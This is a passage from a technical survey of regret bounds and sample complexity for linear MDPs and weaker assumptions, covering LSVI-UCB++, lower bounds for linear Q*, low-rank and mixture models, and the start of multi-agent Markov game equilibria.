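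The agent can't compute V_k − V* because it doesn't know V*, so it also keeps a pessimistic estimate V̌_k, computed like the optimistic estimate V_k but with the bonus subtracted. V* lies between the two, so V_k − V* is at most V_k − V̌_k. A quantity between 0 and H has a variance of at most H times its mean, so the variance of V_k − V* over the next state is at most H times the mean of V_k − V̌_k, which the agent can calculate.

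The estimated variance σ² is the sum of the regression estimate, an allowance E for the error in that estimate, an allowance D for V_k − V*, and H. D is the variance bound multiplied by d³H to pay for the covering. The weight is then

σ̄² = max{σ², H, 4d⁶H⁴u}.

The last term reduces the influence of any observation in a direction the agent has rarely tried. The confidence bound depends on both the variance and the largest single product of noise and uncertainty, and the last term keeps that product small.

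The algorithm listing in the paper has H as the lower limit for σ̄, but the proof uses √H, as in the formula above. If σ̄ were always at least H, the weights would sum to at least H³K instead of H²K, and the bound would be d√(H⁴K), the same as ELEANOR's.

The proof could be circular, because the small bonus is valid only if the weights are large enough, and the weights are large enough only if V_k and V̌_k enclose V*. To avoid this, He et al. first prove cruder confidence bounds, with a multiplier of order √(d³H²), which hold regardless of the weights. They then work backwards from the last step. If V_k and V̌_k enclose V* at step h + 1, the weights at step h cover the true variances, so the small bonus is valid at step h and V_k and V̌_k enclose V* there too.

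### Keeping the estimates monotone

The agent fixes the weight of an observation when it records it, but uses the observation in every later regression. The weight from episode 5 must therefore also account for the variance of V_k − V* in episode 5,000. It does so if V_k never increases, because V_k − V* then never exceeds its value in episode 5.

Optimistic estimates can increase, though. With a single feature that always equals 1, λ = β = 1 and equal weights, a first target of 0 gives an estimate plus bonus of 0 + 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If the next target is 1, the sum rises to 1/3 + 1/√3 ≈ 0.91.

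LSVI-UCB++ prevents this by taking the minimum of the new estimate and the previous one, which is still optimistic because both are. It also takes the maximum of successive pessimistic estimates. The resulting value function is a minimum of as many functions as there have been updates, and each function has about d² parameters. If the agent updated after every episode, the logarithm of the covering number would be of order d²K, and the guarantee would be useless. The determinant-doubling rule limits the number of updates to about dH, so the logarithm is of order d³H.

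In the published listing, the agent records an update as soon as it has processed the last step, H. If implemented as written, the determinant test then fails for all the earlier steps, so their estimates never change. An implementation should instead record the update only after processing all H steps, as Zhang and colleagues do.

Rare updates also reduce the running time of LSVI-UCB++ to order d⁴H³AK operations, compared with d²AHK² for LSVI-UCB, so LSVI-UCB++ is faster once K exceeds about d²H². For d = H = 10, this threshold is 10,000 episodes, and at a million episodes the formulas differ by a factor of 100.

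If every episode starts in the same state, the pessimistic estimates also let the agent finish with a single near-optimal policy, instead of picking one of the K policies at random. This policy takes the action with the highest pessimistic estimate. He and colleagues remark that the algorithm's final policy is near-optimal because the difference V_k − V̌_k at the starting state never increases. That holds for the pessimistic policy but is not quite right for the one the agent follows while exploring. Suppose a well-known action is worth 0.9, and a little-known one is worth 0 but has an optimistic estimate of 1. The best optimistic and pessimistic values differ by only about 0.1, yet the exploring agent takes the little-known action and loses 0.9. Their bound on the average difference implies that the pessimistic policy is within ε of optimal after about d⁴H⁵/ε² episodes when ε is small. That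 is d²H² times as many as with a random choice, but the agent can compute the difference itself and stop once it is below ε.

### An error and two repairs

Hu and colleagues were the first to publish a rate of d√(H³K) for an efficient algorithm, at ICML 2022. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB+, already used variance weights and the split of V_k. To handle estimates that increase, they added an "over-optimistic" value function, which had a larger bonus and was meant to stay above all later optimistic estimates.

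The proof that it does so contains an error, which He et al. located in the last inequality of one lemma. The step requires the optimistic estimate in an earlier episode to be at least as large as the one in a later episode. The proof infers this from the fact that the over-optimistic function in the earlier episode is at least as large as the later optimistic estimate. But that function can exceed both estimates even when the later one is larger, so the inequality does not follow. Without this lemma, an old weight may be smaller than the variance it has to cover, and the proof of the small bonus fails.

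Agarwal and colleagues found the error independently, and both groups published repairs in December 2022. Jiafan He and colleagues dropped the over-optimistic function in favour of the running minimum with rare updates. Agarwal and colleagues kept it but computed it by unweighted regression, so that its accuracy doesn't depend on the weights it is used to justify. Their agent normally follows the optimistic estimates, but if these fall too far below the over-optimistic ones at some step, it switches to those for the rest of the episode. Its actions therefore depend on the states it visited earlier in the episode as well as the current one.

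Hu and colleagues have since used the rare-update technique to correct their paper. In their erratum, they credit He and colleagues for the technique and acknowledge both groups as the first to achieve the optimal rate.

### How many episodes the guarantee needs

The full bound for LSVI-UCB++ is d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸, up to logarithmic factors. The second term doesn't grow with K, so authors often omit it. For d = H = 10, the second term is 10¹⁵, while the first is about 316√K.

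Regret can't exceed HK, so when d = H = 10 the bound is uninformative until K passes d⁷H⁷ = 10¹⁴ episodes. It improves on LSVI-UCB's bound (about 3,160√K) only beyond d¹¹H¹² = 10²³ episodes. A simulator running a billion episodes per second would need about three million years to complete that many. The leading term exceeds the lower-order term only beyond d¹²H¹³ = 10²⁵ episodes.

Other versions have smaller constant terms. The bound of Agarwal and colleagues is d√(HK) + d⁶H⁵ when the total reward per episode is at most 1, which becomes d√(H³K) + d⁶H⁶ for rewards of up to 1 per step. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues analysed a slightly modified LSVI-UCB++, in which the last term of the weight is 2d³H²u instead of 4d⁶H⁴u. They focused on problems with a gap between the best action and the others, but an intermediate inequality in their proof doesn't involve the gap and implies an expected regret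 of order d√(H³K) + d⁶H⁵ in general, although they don't state this.

| Bound | Constant term | Below HK from | Below LSVI-UCB's from | Leading term dominates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | none | 10⁵ | – | – |
| LSVI-UCB++ (He and colleagues) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 10²⁵ |
| VOQL (Agarwal and colleagues) | 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁹ |
| LSVI-UCB++ (Zhang and colleagues) | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

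The last three columns count episodes for d = H = 10, without constants and logarithms.

Much of the constant term comes from D, the allowance for V_k − V*. The proof bounds the sum of V_k − V̌_k along the agent's path by about d²H^3.5·√K. D multiplies this by d³H², so the weights sum to about H²K + d⁵H^5.5·√K. The first term exceeds the second only when K is above d¹⁰H⁷, which is 10¹⁷ in the example and matches the last entry in the table. Any further improvement would probably need a way to handle the covering argument that inflates D less.

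The weights also make the algorithm slow to start if its parameters are set as the theory prescribes. Initially Λ = λI = 0.01·I, so a feature vector of length 1 has uncertainty u = 10, and the formula of He and colleagues gives σ̄² ≥ 4 × 10¹¹. Each episode then adds only a few trillionths to a matrix whose diagonal entries start at 0.01. If the agent repeats the same features, the determinant first doubles after about three billion episodes. Until then every Q estimate equals H, and the agent's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. With the 2026 weights, the first doubling takes about 17,000 episodes. In simulations with much smaller multipliers, LSVI-UCB++ did better than LSVI-UCB within 20,000 episodes, so the algorithm can be useful after far fewer episodes than its guarantee needs to become informative.

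Tabular theory had a similar limitation until Zhang, Chen and coauthors removed UCBVI's long burn-in. These bounds do not establish whether an efficient algorithm can achieve d√(H³K) for linear MDPs at realistic values of K.

### When the best action is clearly better

The rate d√(H³K) is for the worst case, in which the gaps between actions shrink as K grows. The two-state problem is an example, since q is about 1/√(HK). If the problem stays fixed while K grows, its smallest positive gap, Δ, also stays fixed, and regret eventually grows only logarithmically in K.

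For LSVI-UCB, earlier work had established an expected regret of order d³H⁵/Δ, up to logarithms. To derive their bound of d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵ for LSVI-UCB++, Zhang and colleagues look at each episode from the first step at which the agent takes a suboptimal action. Let L be the number of episodes with such a step, and X the total amount by which the agent's estimates exceed the true value of its policy at those steps. Each of these overestimates is at least Δ, because otherwise the agent would have preferred the best action, so ΔL ≤ X. The variance argument, applied only to the remainders of these L episodes, gives

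X ≤ d⁶H⁵ + d√(H³L), up to logarithms.

Substituting L ≤ X/Δ puts X on both sides, and solving for X gives d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵. The expected regret is at most X.

For d = H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the new bound has a leading term of 10⁶ and a constant term of 10¹¹. The older bound for LSVI-UCB is 10⁹, so it gives the better guarantee here despite its worse dependence on d and H. The new bound is smaller only when Δ is below about 1/d³, or 0.001.

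Zhang and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has expected regret of at least order dH³ log K/Δ on some linear MDP with gap Δ, once K is at least (dH³/Δ²)². This is the form expected from bandit theory, where ruling out one inferior option takes about (variance/Δ²) · log K trials. Each trial adds Δ to the regret, for a total of (variance/Δ) · log K. With about dH separate things to learn and a variance of order H², the regret adds up to order dH³ log K/Δ.

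The logarithm is consistent with Cert-LSVI-UCB's high-probability regret bound, which doesn't grow with K. That bound contains log(1/δ), where δ is the probability that it fails. Bounding the expected regret requires δ of about 1/K so that the rare failures don't dominate, and log(1/δ) is then about log K.

The upper and lower bounds now differ by a factor of d. Another result in the same paper suggests that the usual optimistic algorithms can't remove this factor. Zhang and colleagues consider algorithms that fit their estimates by weighted or unweighted ridge regression and always add a bonus of the form β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). This class includes LSVI-UCB and LSVI-UCB++. For sufficiently large K, each such algorithm has regret of at least order d²H³/Δ on some linear MDP. Either a different way of exploring reduces regret by a factor of d when gaps are large, or the general lower bound is too low.

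### Removing the horizon

The factor √(H³) in the optimal rate depends on two conventions. First, each step can give a reward of up to 1. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1 instead, all values shrink by a factor of H, and the rate becomes d√(HK). Second, transitions can vary by step, which accounts for the remaining √H. If the total reward is at most 1 and the transitions are the same at every step, long episodes might be no harder to learn from than short ones.

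Researchers had already proved horizon-free bounds, which depend on the horizon H at most through logarithms, for tabular problems and linear mixture MDPs. Linear mixture MDPs are a related model in which the transition probabilities are a combination of known base models. The proofs for both settings estimate the transition model. In a linear MDP the transition model can have infinitely many parameters, so the learner has to estimate value functions directly. Even when the transitions are the same at every step, the value functions change from step to step because fewer steps remain. Agarwal and colleagues noted that their analysis doesn't immediately extend to this case.

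Zhang, Lee and coauthors gave the first horizon-free bound for linear MDPs in *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024). They fit several weighted regressions to the value functions and prove that the functions' total variance across all steps is at most polynomial in d. Their regret grows like √K but with a higher power of d than the optimal rate, so it improves on that rate when episodes are very long compared with the number of features. This doesn't contradict the lower bound d√(H³K), because in the two-state problem behind that bound, the agent has to learn different signs at each step.

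## Weakening the linearity assumption

An agent can learn a linear MDP in polynomial time, without a simulator, from a number of episodes polynomial in d, H and 1/ε. Theorists have relaxed the definition to see which of these guarantees still hold. Small errors in the linear formula have a limited effect. Several weaker conditions still allow learning from polynomially many samples, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that works under them in general. If only the optimal Q-function is linear, learning can require exponentially many samples.

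### Nearly linear problems

An MDP is ζ-approximately linear if, for every state and action, a linear formula gives the expected reward and the probability of every set of next states to within ζ. In the three-state problem, action a in state 1 and action b in state 2 have the same features, and both lead to state 1 with probability 0.8. Suppose b in state 2 instead led to state 1 with probability 0.82 and to state 2 with probability 0.18. The best linear formula would then give state 1 a probability of 0.81 for both actions, so ζ would be 0.01.

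Jin and colleagues proved that LSVI-UCB, with its bonus enlarged to allow for ζ, has regret of order

√(d³H⁴K) + ζdH²K,

up to logarithms. (They write the extra term as ζdHT.) With d = H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, the extra term is 1 per episode, a tenth of the maximum reward. The usual term is larger until K reaches d/ζ², or ten million episodes, so the misspecification matters little before then. After that, the guaranteed average shortfall stays at about 1 however long the agent plays. With ζ = 1/(dH) = 0.01, the extra term is H per episode and the guarantee is empty.

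The extra regret comes from bias in the regression. If every regression target is off by up to ζH, the estimate for a state-action pair can be off by ζH√k times its uncertainty after k episodes, because these errors can all have the same sign, whereas random errors would partly cancel. Jin and colleagues use a slightly larger bonus, ζH√(dk) times the uncertainty. The uncertainties sum to about √(dK) at each of the H steps, so the extra regret is about ζH√(dK) · H · √(dK) = ζdH²K.

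ζ is the largest error over all states and actions, so one badly modelled action can make the theorem's guarantee vacuous, even if a good policy never takes that action.

### Linear Bellman completeness

In a linear MDP, the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in φ(s,a). Value iteration without an exploration bonus seems to need much less, because it only backs up functions of the form max_a φ(s,a)ᵀθ. Linear Bellman completeness requires r_h(s,a) + E[max_a′ φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ] to be linear in φ(s,a) for every θ. The near-converse of Jin and colleagues doesn't apply, because it assumes linear backups for every policy, and linear Bellman completeness requires them only for greedy policies.

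Linear Bellman completeness is a weaker condition that admits problems far from being linear MDPs. Suppose a battery starts with any charge between 0 and 1. At each step the agent either keeps the charge or lets half of it drain, and its reward is the charge that remains. Let the remaining charge be the only feature, φ(x,a), which is also the next state, x′. If the next step's Q-function is θφ, its maximum over actions at x′ is θx′ when θ is positive and θx′/2 when θ is negative. Both are multiples of φ(x,a), so the problem is linear Bellman complete with d = 1. Representing it as a linear MDP would take infinitely many features, because the transitions are deterministic and can lead to infinitely many different states.

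Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* that the linear Bellman complete class also contains the linear quadratic regulator, and that least-squares value iteration can diverge without completeness.

Exploration bonuses break the condition. With two batteries, the features are the charges left in each. If Λ is the identity matrix, the bonus is β times the length of φ, which is β at (1,0) and (0,1) but only 0.71β at (½,½), where a linear function would have to equal β. Since the transitions are deterministic, no averaging smooths out the difference, and the regression at the previous step has to fit a nonlinear function. Least squares can then magnify the error at each step back towards the start. Capping the estimates at H causes the same problem.

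*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) showed that an agent can still explore with few samples when the inherent Bellman error is low. This quantity, I, is the largest error that remains when the best linear function approximates the Bellman backup of a linear function. It is zero exactly when the problem is linear Bellman complete. The paper's ELEANOR algorithm perturbs the regression weights at each step instead of adding a bonus at each state, so every value function stays linear. Before each episode, it chooses the perturbations for all H steps together, within their confidence regions, to maximize the starting state's value.

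ELEANOR's regret is d√(H⁴K), with no lower-order terms beyond logarithms, and an inherent Bellman error of I adds √d·H·I·K. For d = H = 10 and I = 0, the bound falls below HK after about 10⁴ episodes, sooner than LSVI-UCB's does. A ζ-approximate linear MDP has an inherent Bellman error of order ζH, which adds √d·ζH² regret per episode, or about 0.32 in the earlier example instead of 1. Zanette and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, including the √d factor on I, although their setting allows a single reward to be as large as the value of a whole episode.

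ELEANOR's optimisation problem is non-convex because the weights at one step enter the previous step's regression targets through a maximum over actions. This makes the algorithm impractical to run, and Zanette and colleagues left open how to solve the problem efficiently.

### The search for an efficient algorithm

Most progress since 2020 has come from adding assumptions. FRANCIS, published the same year as ELEANOR, runs in polynomial time if some policy can reach every direction in feature space. This assumption avoids the problem of hard-to-reach states. Algorithms that first collect a set of policies covering the state space usually treat such states as if they ended the episode. Golowich and Moitra (2024) observe in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* that this changes the transitions and destroys completeness.

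Golowich and Moitra returned to exploration bonuses and designed ones whose Bellman backups are linear. They allow random transitions and don't assume reachability, but they do assume that the weights of the Q-functions are bounded. Their algorithm takes (HdA/ε)^O(A) samples and about as much time, which is polynomial for two or three actions but impractical for fifty. They remark that they know of no other reinforcement learning problem in which a natural method for two actions fails to extend to many.

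Assuming deterministic transitions is another way to make the problem easier. In 2013, Wen and Van Roy solved the case where both transitions and rewards are deterministic. Wu and coauthors allowed random rewards and random starting states in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024), but their algorithm has to maximise linear functions over the features of all states and actions, which LSVI-UCB never does.

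Mhammedi and colleagues removed this requirement in 2026, so the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time when there are finitely many actions. It works forward from the first step, searching at each step for policies whose features lie outside the span of those already found. The search stops when test episodes almost never find a new direction, which happens after at most d additions. With deterministic transitions and known rewards, the regression targets contain no noise, so least squares is exact for every feature vector in the span and errors don't build up from step to step. Finally, the agent estimates the reward weights and plans with the estimated rewards.

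The sample complexity is polynomial but very large. Each test of whether a candidate policy reaches a new direction takes on the order of d⁶H⁶/ε² episodes, or 10¹² for d = H = 10 and ε = 1. By the same kind of count, LSVI-UCB needs 10⁷ episodes for its entire run on a linear MDP. As of July 2026, Mhammedi and colleagues still described the general question, with random transitions and many actions, as open.

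### Linear Q-functions for every policy

In a linear MDP, every policy has a linear Q-function. One could assume only this property, without the conditions on transitions. The resulting class overlaps with the class of Bellman-complete problems, but Zanette and colleagues proved that neither class contains the other.

In the battery example, a policy that keeps the charge when it is above ½ and drains it otherwise has a value that jumps at ½, so its Q-function at the previous step isn't linear in the remaining charge.

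Conversely, every policy can have a linear Q-function in a problem that is neither linear Bellman complete nor a linear MDP. For example, suppose a two-step problem starts in state A. One action in A gives reward 1 and leads to a state with no further reward. The other gives no reward but leads to state B, where every action gives reward 1. Let the feature φ be 1 for every action in A and B, and 0 elsewhere. Every policy then has Q-function φ, because the total reward from A is 1 either way. But the two actions in A have the same feature and different rewards, so the reward is not linear in φ, as both linear Bellman completeness and the linear MDP assumption require.

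State A is harmless because the choice of action there doesn't matter. Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs*, proved that states like A account for the whole difference between this class and linear MDPs. The range of a state is the largest difference in value that the choice of action there can make under any policy. If every state has a range of at least α, the problem is a linear MDP, with weights whose size grows like 1/α. Otherwise, an agent can make the problem linear by taking a fixed action in every low-range state, adding up the rewards until it reaches a state where the choice matters, and treating the whole stretch as one step.

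The agent doesn't know in advance which states to skip. SkippyELEANOR, the algorithm of Weisz and colleagues, keeps an ellipsoid that contains all possible weight vectors at each step and uses it to guess the ranges. It then runs a version of ELEANOR on the shortened problem, and when the data contradict its guess, it shrinks the ellipsoid and tries again. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, the first such result without a simulator. SkippyELEANOR isn't computationally efficient because it has to solve the same optimisation problem as ELEANOR, and Weisz and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

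Polynomial-time algorithms already existed for agents with a simulator. They use policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and they sample the same state repeatedly. An agent without a simulator may never see the same state twice if its starting states are random. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) solved this problem for deterministic transitions with random rewards and starting states. Its algorithm uses only the high-confidence part of each trajectory and stops changing the policy in well-explored states, so the data it keeps always reflect the policy it is evaluating. The 2023 question remains open for random transitions.

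*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) shows that learning can be computationally hard when Q is linear only for a restricted set of policies, rather than for all policies. For a set of greedy policies, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a near-optimal policy unless P = NP. A similar result holds for softmax policies, which choose randomly but favour higher-scoring actions, under a stronger hypothesis about randomised algorithms.

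### A linear optimal Q-function is not enough

An agent only needs Q* to act optimally, so the most natural assumption is that Q* alone is linear. This is enough in a linear bandit. For longer episodes, *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that the number of samples needed can be exponential in the smaller of d and H, even with a simulator.

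The hard problem is a tree with k actions, one of which, a*, is secret. Each action a has its own unit vector v_a. Playing a* at any point gives a reward and ends the episode. Playing any other unused action leads one level deeper, and repeating an action ends the episode with no reward. At the last level, the other actions can also give a reward, but only with very small probability.

The features must make Q* linear without revealing the secret action a*. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a space of d − 1 dimensions contains exponentially many unit vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other, about e^((d−1)/200) of them if their inner products are at most 1/5 in absolute value. Each action a is assigned one of these vectors, v_a, and its features are a constant followed by a multiple of v_a. The unknown weight vector is proportional to (1, v_{a*}). The inner product of the weights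 and features is therefore large for a* and smaller for every other action, close to a common baseline.

Those smaller values must also be correct. After a wrong action, the best the agent can do is play the secret action a* at the next level, so the wrong action's value must equal the reward for a* there. For long episodes, the reward for a* is about 0.53 at the first level and between 0.13 and 0.27 at the second, and both ends of that range halve at each later level. Weisz and colleagues choose the multiple of v_a at each node so that the values match whichever action is secret. The features are the same for every possible a*, so the agent cannot identify a* from them.

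At the last level, the coin's probability of heads has shrunk to at most 1/(3·2^H). An agent can therefore find a* only by trying the actions one after another or by tossing coins about 2^H times in the hope of seeing a head.

To turn this into a proof, Weisz and colleagues compare the tree with a copy that has no secret action and never gives any reward. If the agent makes at most k/4 queries in the copy, there is some action that it tries with probability at most 1/4. They then make that action the secret one. Until the agent tries it, the only possible sign of it is a head, and with fewer than about 0.86 · 2^H queries, the chance of seeing no heads is at least 3/4. With probability at least (3/4)² = 9/16, the agent therefore neither tries the secret action nor sees a head. Choosing any other action at the start gives a value at least 1/4 below the optimum.

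With 60 steps and about 8,600 features, the agent needs on the order of 10¹⁸ queries. Each extra step doubles the number of coin tosses, and every 139 extra features double the number of actions. The same paper shows that ordinary least-squares value iteration succeeds with about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries, where δ is the permitted shortfall, so the number of queries needed grows at most exponentially in H.

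Only the coins at the last level of the tree are random. Without that noise, the problem would be easy, because each wrong prediction would eliminate one dimension of the possible weight vectors. Wen and Van Roy's algorithm for fully deterministic problems plays a suboptimal policy in at most d episodes.

The hard problem needs exponentially many actions, which leaves open whether having fewer would help. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) proves that the query count is still exponential in min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) when the number of actions is only on the order of that minimum. This also rules out replacing one choice among A actions with log₂A yes-or-no choices, because features for the resulting longer problem cannot be built efficiently. With a fixed number of actions, polynomially many queries are enough if V* is linear,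 or if Q* is linear and the transitions are deterministic.

The same paper also shows, more surprisingly, that if V* and Q* are both linear in every state, polynomially many queries are enough for any number of actions. If they are linear only in the states the agent can reach, the exponential bound applies again. Knowing that they are also linear in unreachable states therefore helps the agent learn.

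In the tree, the gap between the best action and the others shrinks exponentially with depth. A fixed gap helps when the learner has a simulator, but *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves that it doesn't help without one. Its construction keeps the values large but makes the probability of reaching the deeper levels exponentially small.

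### Unknown and sparse features

So far, the agent has known φ. In a low-rank MDP, the transition probabilities have the same form, ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(s′)⟩, but the agent knows only that φ belongs to some class of candidates, such as the functions a certain neural network can represent. This is closer to practice, where people rarely have good features in advance.

Few samples are still enough when the feature map must be learned. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm FLAMBE combines feature learning and optimistic planning with a sample complexity polynomial in the rank, H and 1/ε. The number of candidate feature maps typically enters only through its logarithm, as in the covering argument for LSVI-UCB, so a million candidates add a factor of about 14.

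These algorithms can't run in polynomial time on low-rank MDPs in general without further help, although the survey describes them as polynomial-time. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that learning is computationally hard in a family of low-rank MDPs where few samples suffice. Practical versions use an optimiser to search over candidate features and assume that it succeeds. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) proposes a provably efficient actor-critic method, which alternates between improving a policy and estimating its value, for low-rank MDPs whose true model lies in a known class. Given the hardness result, any such efficiency must depend on an optimiser or on structure beyond the low-rank form.

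Sparse linear MDPs lie between linear and low-rank MDPs. The agent knows d features, but only s of them matter, and it doesn't know which. With d = 1,000 and s = 5, there are about 8 × 10¹² possible subsets. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 30, so few samples are enough in principle, but trying each subset is impractical. In 2024, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose number of episodes is polynomial in s and log d. Mhammedi and colleagues credit this result and several others to policy covers, the approach that fails under Bellman completeness.

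### Linear mixture MDPs

A linear mixture MDP is linear in a different place. There are d known transition models P_1, …, P_d, and the true one is a weighted combination of them:

P(s′|s,a) = θ_1P_1(s′|s,a) + … + θ_dP_d(s′|s,a).

In a linear mixture MDP, the transition model is a weighted combination of d known models, such as five epidemic simulators, with unknown weights. The agent has to learn only the d weights, whereas a linear MDP has d unknown measures over all the states.

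Linear MDPs and linear mixture MDPs overlap, but neither class contains the other. Every tabular problem is a linear MDP with d = SA, but as a mixture it needs about S²A base models, one for each possible transition. Conversely, a mixture of two deterministic models with a million states is easy to learn, but may need a million features as a linear MDP. A later model by Yang and Wang, which Jin and colleagues contrast with their own, belongs to both classes. Its transitions are P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀMψ(s′), where φ and ψ are known and M is a finite matrix. This is a linear MDP with μ(s′) = Mψ(s′), and also a mixture whose weights are the entries of M.

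The regression also differs in a mixture, where E[V(s′)] is linear in θ but the features are the averages of V under each base model, so they change whenever V does. The agent has to compute those averages, which is fast with a good simulator of each base model and slow if it means summing over an enormous state space. In 2021 Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári proved that the best regret for linear mixtures is also of order d√(H³K) when d and K are large enough. The two models can have the same rate for different reasons, so a bound for one doesn't imply a bound for the other.

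### Bellman rank and later measures

Researchers have also looked for a single number that measures how many samples a problem needs. In 2017 Jiang and coauthors proposed the Bellman rank, which is the rank of a table with one row for each policy and one column for each candidate Q-function. Each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error at step h on the states that the policy reaches. In a linear MDP the Bellman rank is at most d, because the distribution of states at step h is linear in the policy's expected features at step h − 1. Each entry is therefore the inner product of a d-dimensional vector that depends on the policy and another that depends on the candidate. This argument does not require the agent to know φ, so it also covers low-rank MDPs.

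Jiang and coauthors' algorithm, OLIVE, needs few samples when the Bellman rank and the number of actions are small, but Jin and colleagues note that it isn't computationally efficient in general and has no √K regret bound. Later measures, including the Bellman eluder dimension and bilinear classes, cover more problems, such as linear Bellman completeness. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, no computationally efficient algorithm is known for any of these measures in general. Some measures are also too pessimistic to be useful in practice. The eluder dimension measures how long a function class can keep fitting arbitrary data. According to *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025), it can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network, which would make common test environments look infinitely hard.

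| Class | Polynomially many samples? | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | yes | yes |
| ζ-approximate linear MDP | yes, down to an error of order ζdH² | yes |
| Linear Bellman completeness | yes | with deterministic transitions or very few actions; otherwise open (July 2026) |
| Linear Q for every policy | yes | with deterministic transitions or a simulator; otherwise no known algorithm |
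| Linear Q* only | no | no |
| Low-rank MDP | yes, given a class of candidate features | no, under a cryptographic assumption |
| Sparse linear MDP | yes, polynomial in s and log d | yes |
| Linear mixture MDP | yes | yes, if averages under the base models are cheap |
| Low Bellman rank | yes, with few actions | not in general, since it contains low-rank MDPs |

### The case for and against the linear MDP as the reference

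The main argument for the linear MDP is computational. Among the classes in the table that strictly contain it, only its ζ-approximate version has a polynomial-time algorithm without restrictions on the transitions, the number of actions or the agent's access to the problem. A researcher who proposes a new model can therefore compare both running times and sample counts with those for the linear MDP. ELEANOR does not allow the running-time comparison, because nobody can run it on a problem of substantial size.

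The linear MDP also makes it easy to see why weaker assumptions give worse guarantees. Its proofs average over the next state to remove the nonlinearity of bonuses, caps and maxima, and a worse guarantee can usually be traced to a step that needed this averaging. Under Bellman completeness, averaging is no longer guaranteed to remove the nonlinearity of the bonus. With a linear Q* alone, the regression targets stop being linear as soon as the value estimates are wrong, and errors can double at every step.

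The first objection to the linear MDP assumption is that it is often unrealistic. The feature dimension d is rarely small when each action leads to only a few states. The linear quadratic regulator, which engineers have solved for decades, isn't a linear MDP with finitely many features, and neither is the battery. Practitioners also usually don't have the feature map φ, and the hardness result for low-rank MDPs means that finding it can be the hard part.

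The boundary may also reflect the available proofs more than the problems themselves. Linear Q-functions for every policy are enough for sample efficiency, and the 2023 result shows that such a problem can be reduced to a linear MDP. The remaining gap is computational, and it has narrowed with efficient algorithms for problems with few actions in 2024 and for both classes under deterministic transitions in 2026. A polynomial-time algorithm for Bellman completeness in general would remove the strongest reason for stopping at linear MDPs. It would probably not make them obsolete immediately, because the bounds for current algorithms outside the class are polynomials of very high degree, while the best rate for linear MDPs is known up to logarithmic factors when K is large.

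## Judging extensions to several agents

LSVI-UCB can keep reusing old transitions because the next-state probabilities depend only on the state and the agent's own action. When several agents learn at once, these probabilities also depend on the other agents' actions, and those agents change their behaviour as they learn. The goal is also less clear, because there may be no single policy that is best for everyone.

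### Markov games and their equilibria

A Markov game has m players. At step h they all observe the state s and choose actions a_1, …, a_m at the same time, with A_i actions available to player i. Player i receives a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and on everyone's actions. With m = 1 this is an ordinary MDP. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's reward is the other's loss.

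If the other players never change their policies, player i faces an MDP, and the optimal policy in that MDP is player i's best response. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain more than ε by changing policy alone. Theorists use three versions of this idea:

- In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently, and no player gains more than ε by switching to a best response.
- In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), the players may coordinate through a shared random signal that recommends an action to each of them. No player gains more than ε by deciding in advance to ignore the signal.
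- In a correlated equilibrium (CE), no player gains more than ε even by looking at the recommendation first and then swapping it for another action.

Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who waits gets 0.5. A driver who goes gets 1 if the other waits and 0 if the other also goes. If a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each is equally likely to get green, obeying it gives each driver 0.75 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium (CE), because going on red gives a driver 0 instead of 0.5, and waiting on green gives 0.5 instead of 1. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, which requires the drivers to act independently. Without a light, the only Nash equilibrium that treats the drivers alike has each going at random half the time, which gives each 0.5 on average.

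Now add a third action, going slowly, which gives a driver 0.9 if the other driver waits and 0 otherwise. A light that shows "go slowly" in place of green gives each driver 0.7 on average. It is a CCE, since a driver who always went at full speed, or always waited, would average 0.5. It isn't a CE, since a driver told to go slowly would do better by going at full speed.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium (CE), and every CE is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). In two-player zero-sum games the distinction matters little, because the players' marginal strategies in any CCE form a Nash equilibrium.

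With more players or general rewards, Nash equilibria are hard to compute and can be hard to learn. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, cite results showing that computing one is PPAD-hard and that learning one can take a number of samples exponential in m. PPAD-hardness means that a polynomial-time method would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Neither obstacle applies to a CCE, so most work on many players looks for a CCE instead.

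### Six tests

A linear MDP result sets a standard on six points, and an extension can fall short on any of them.

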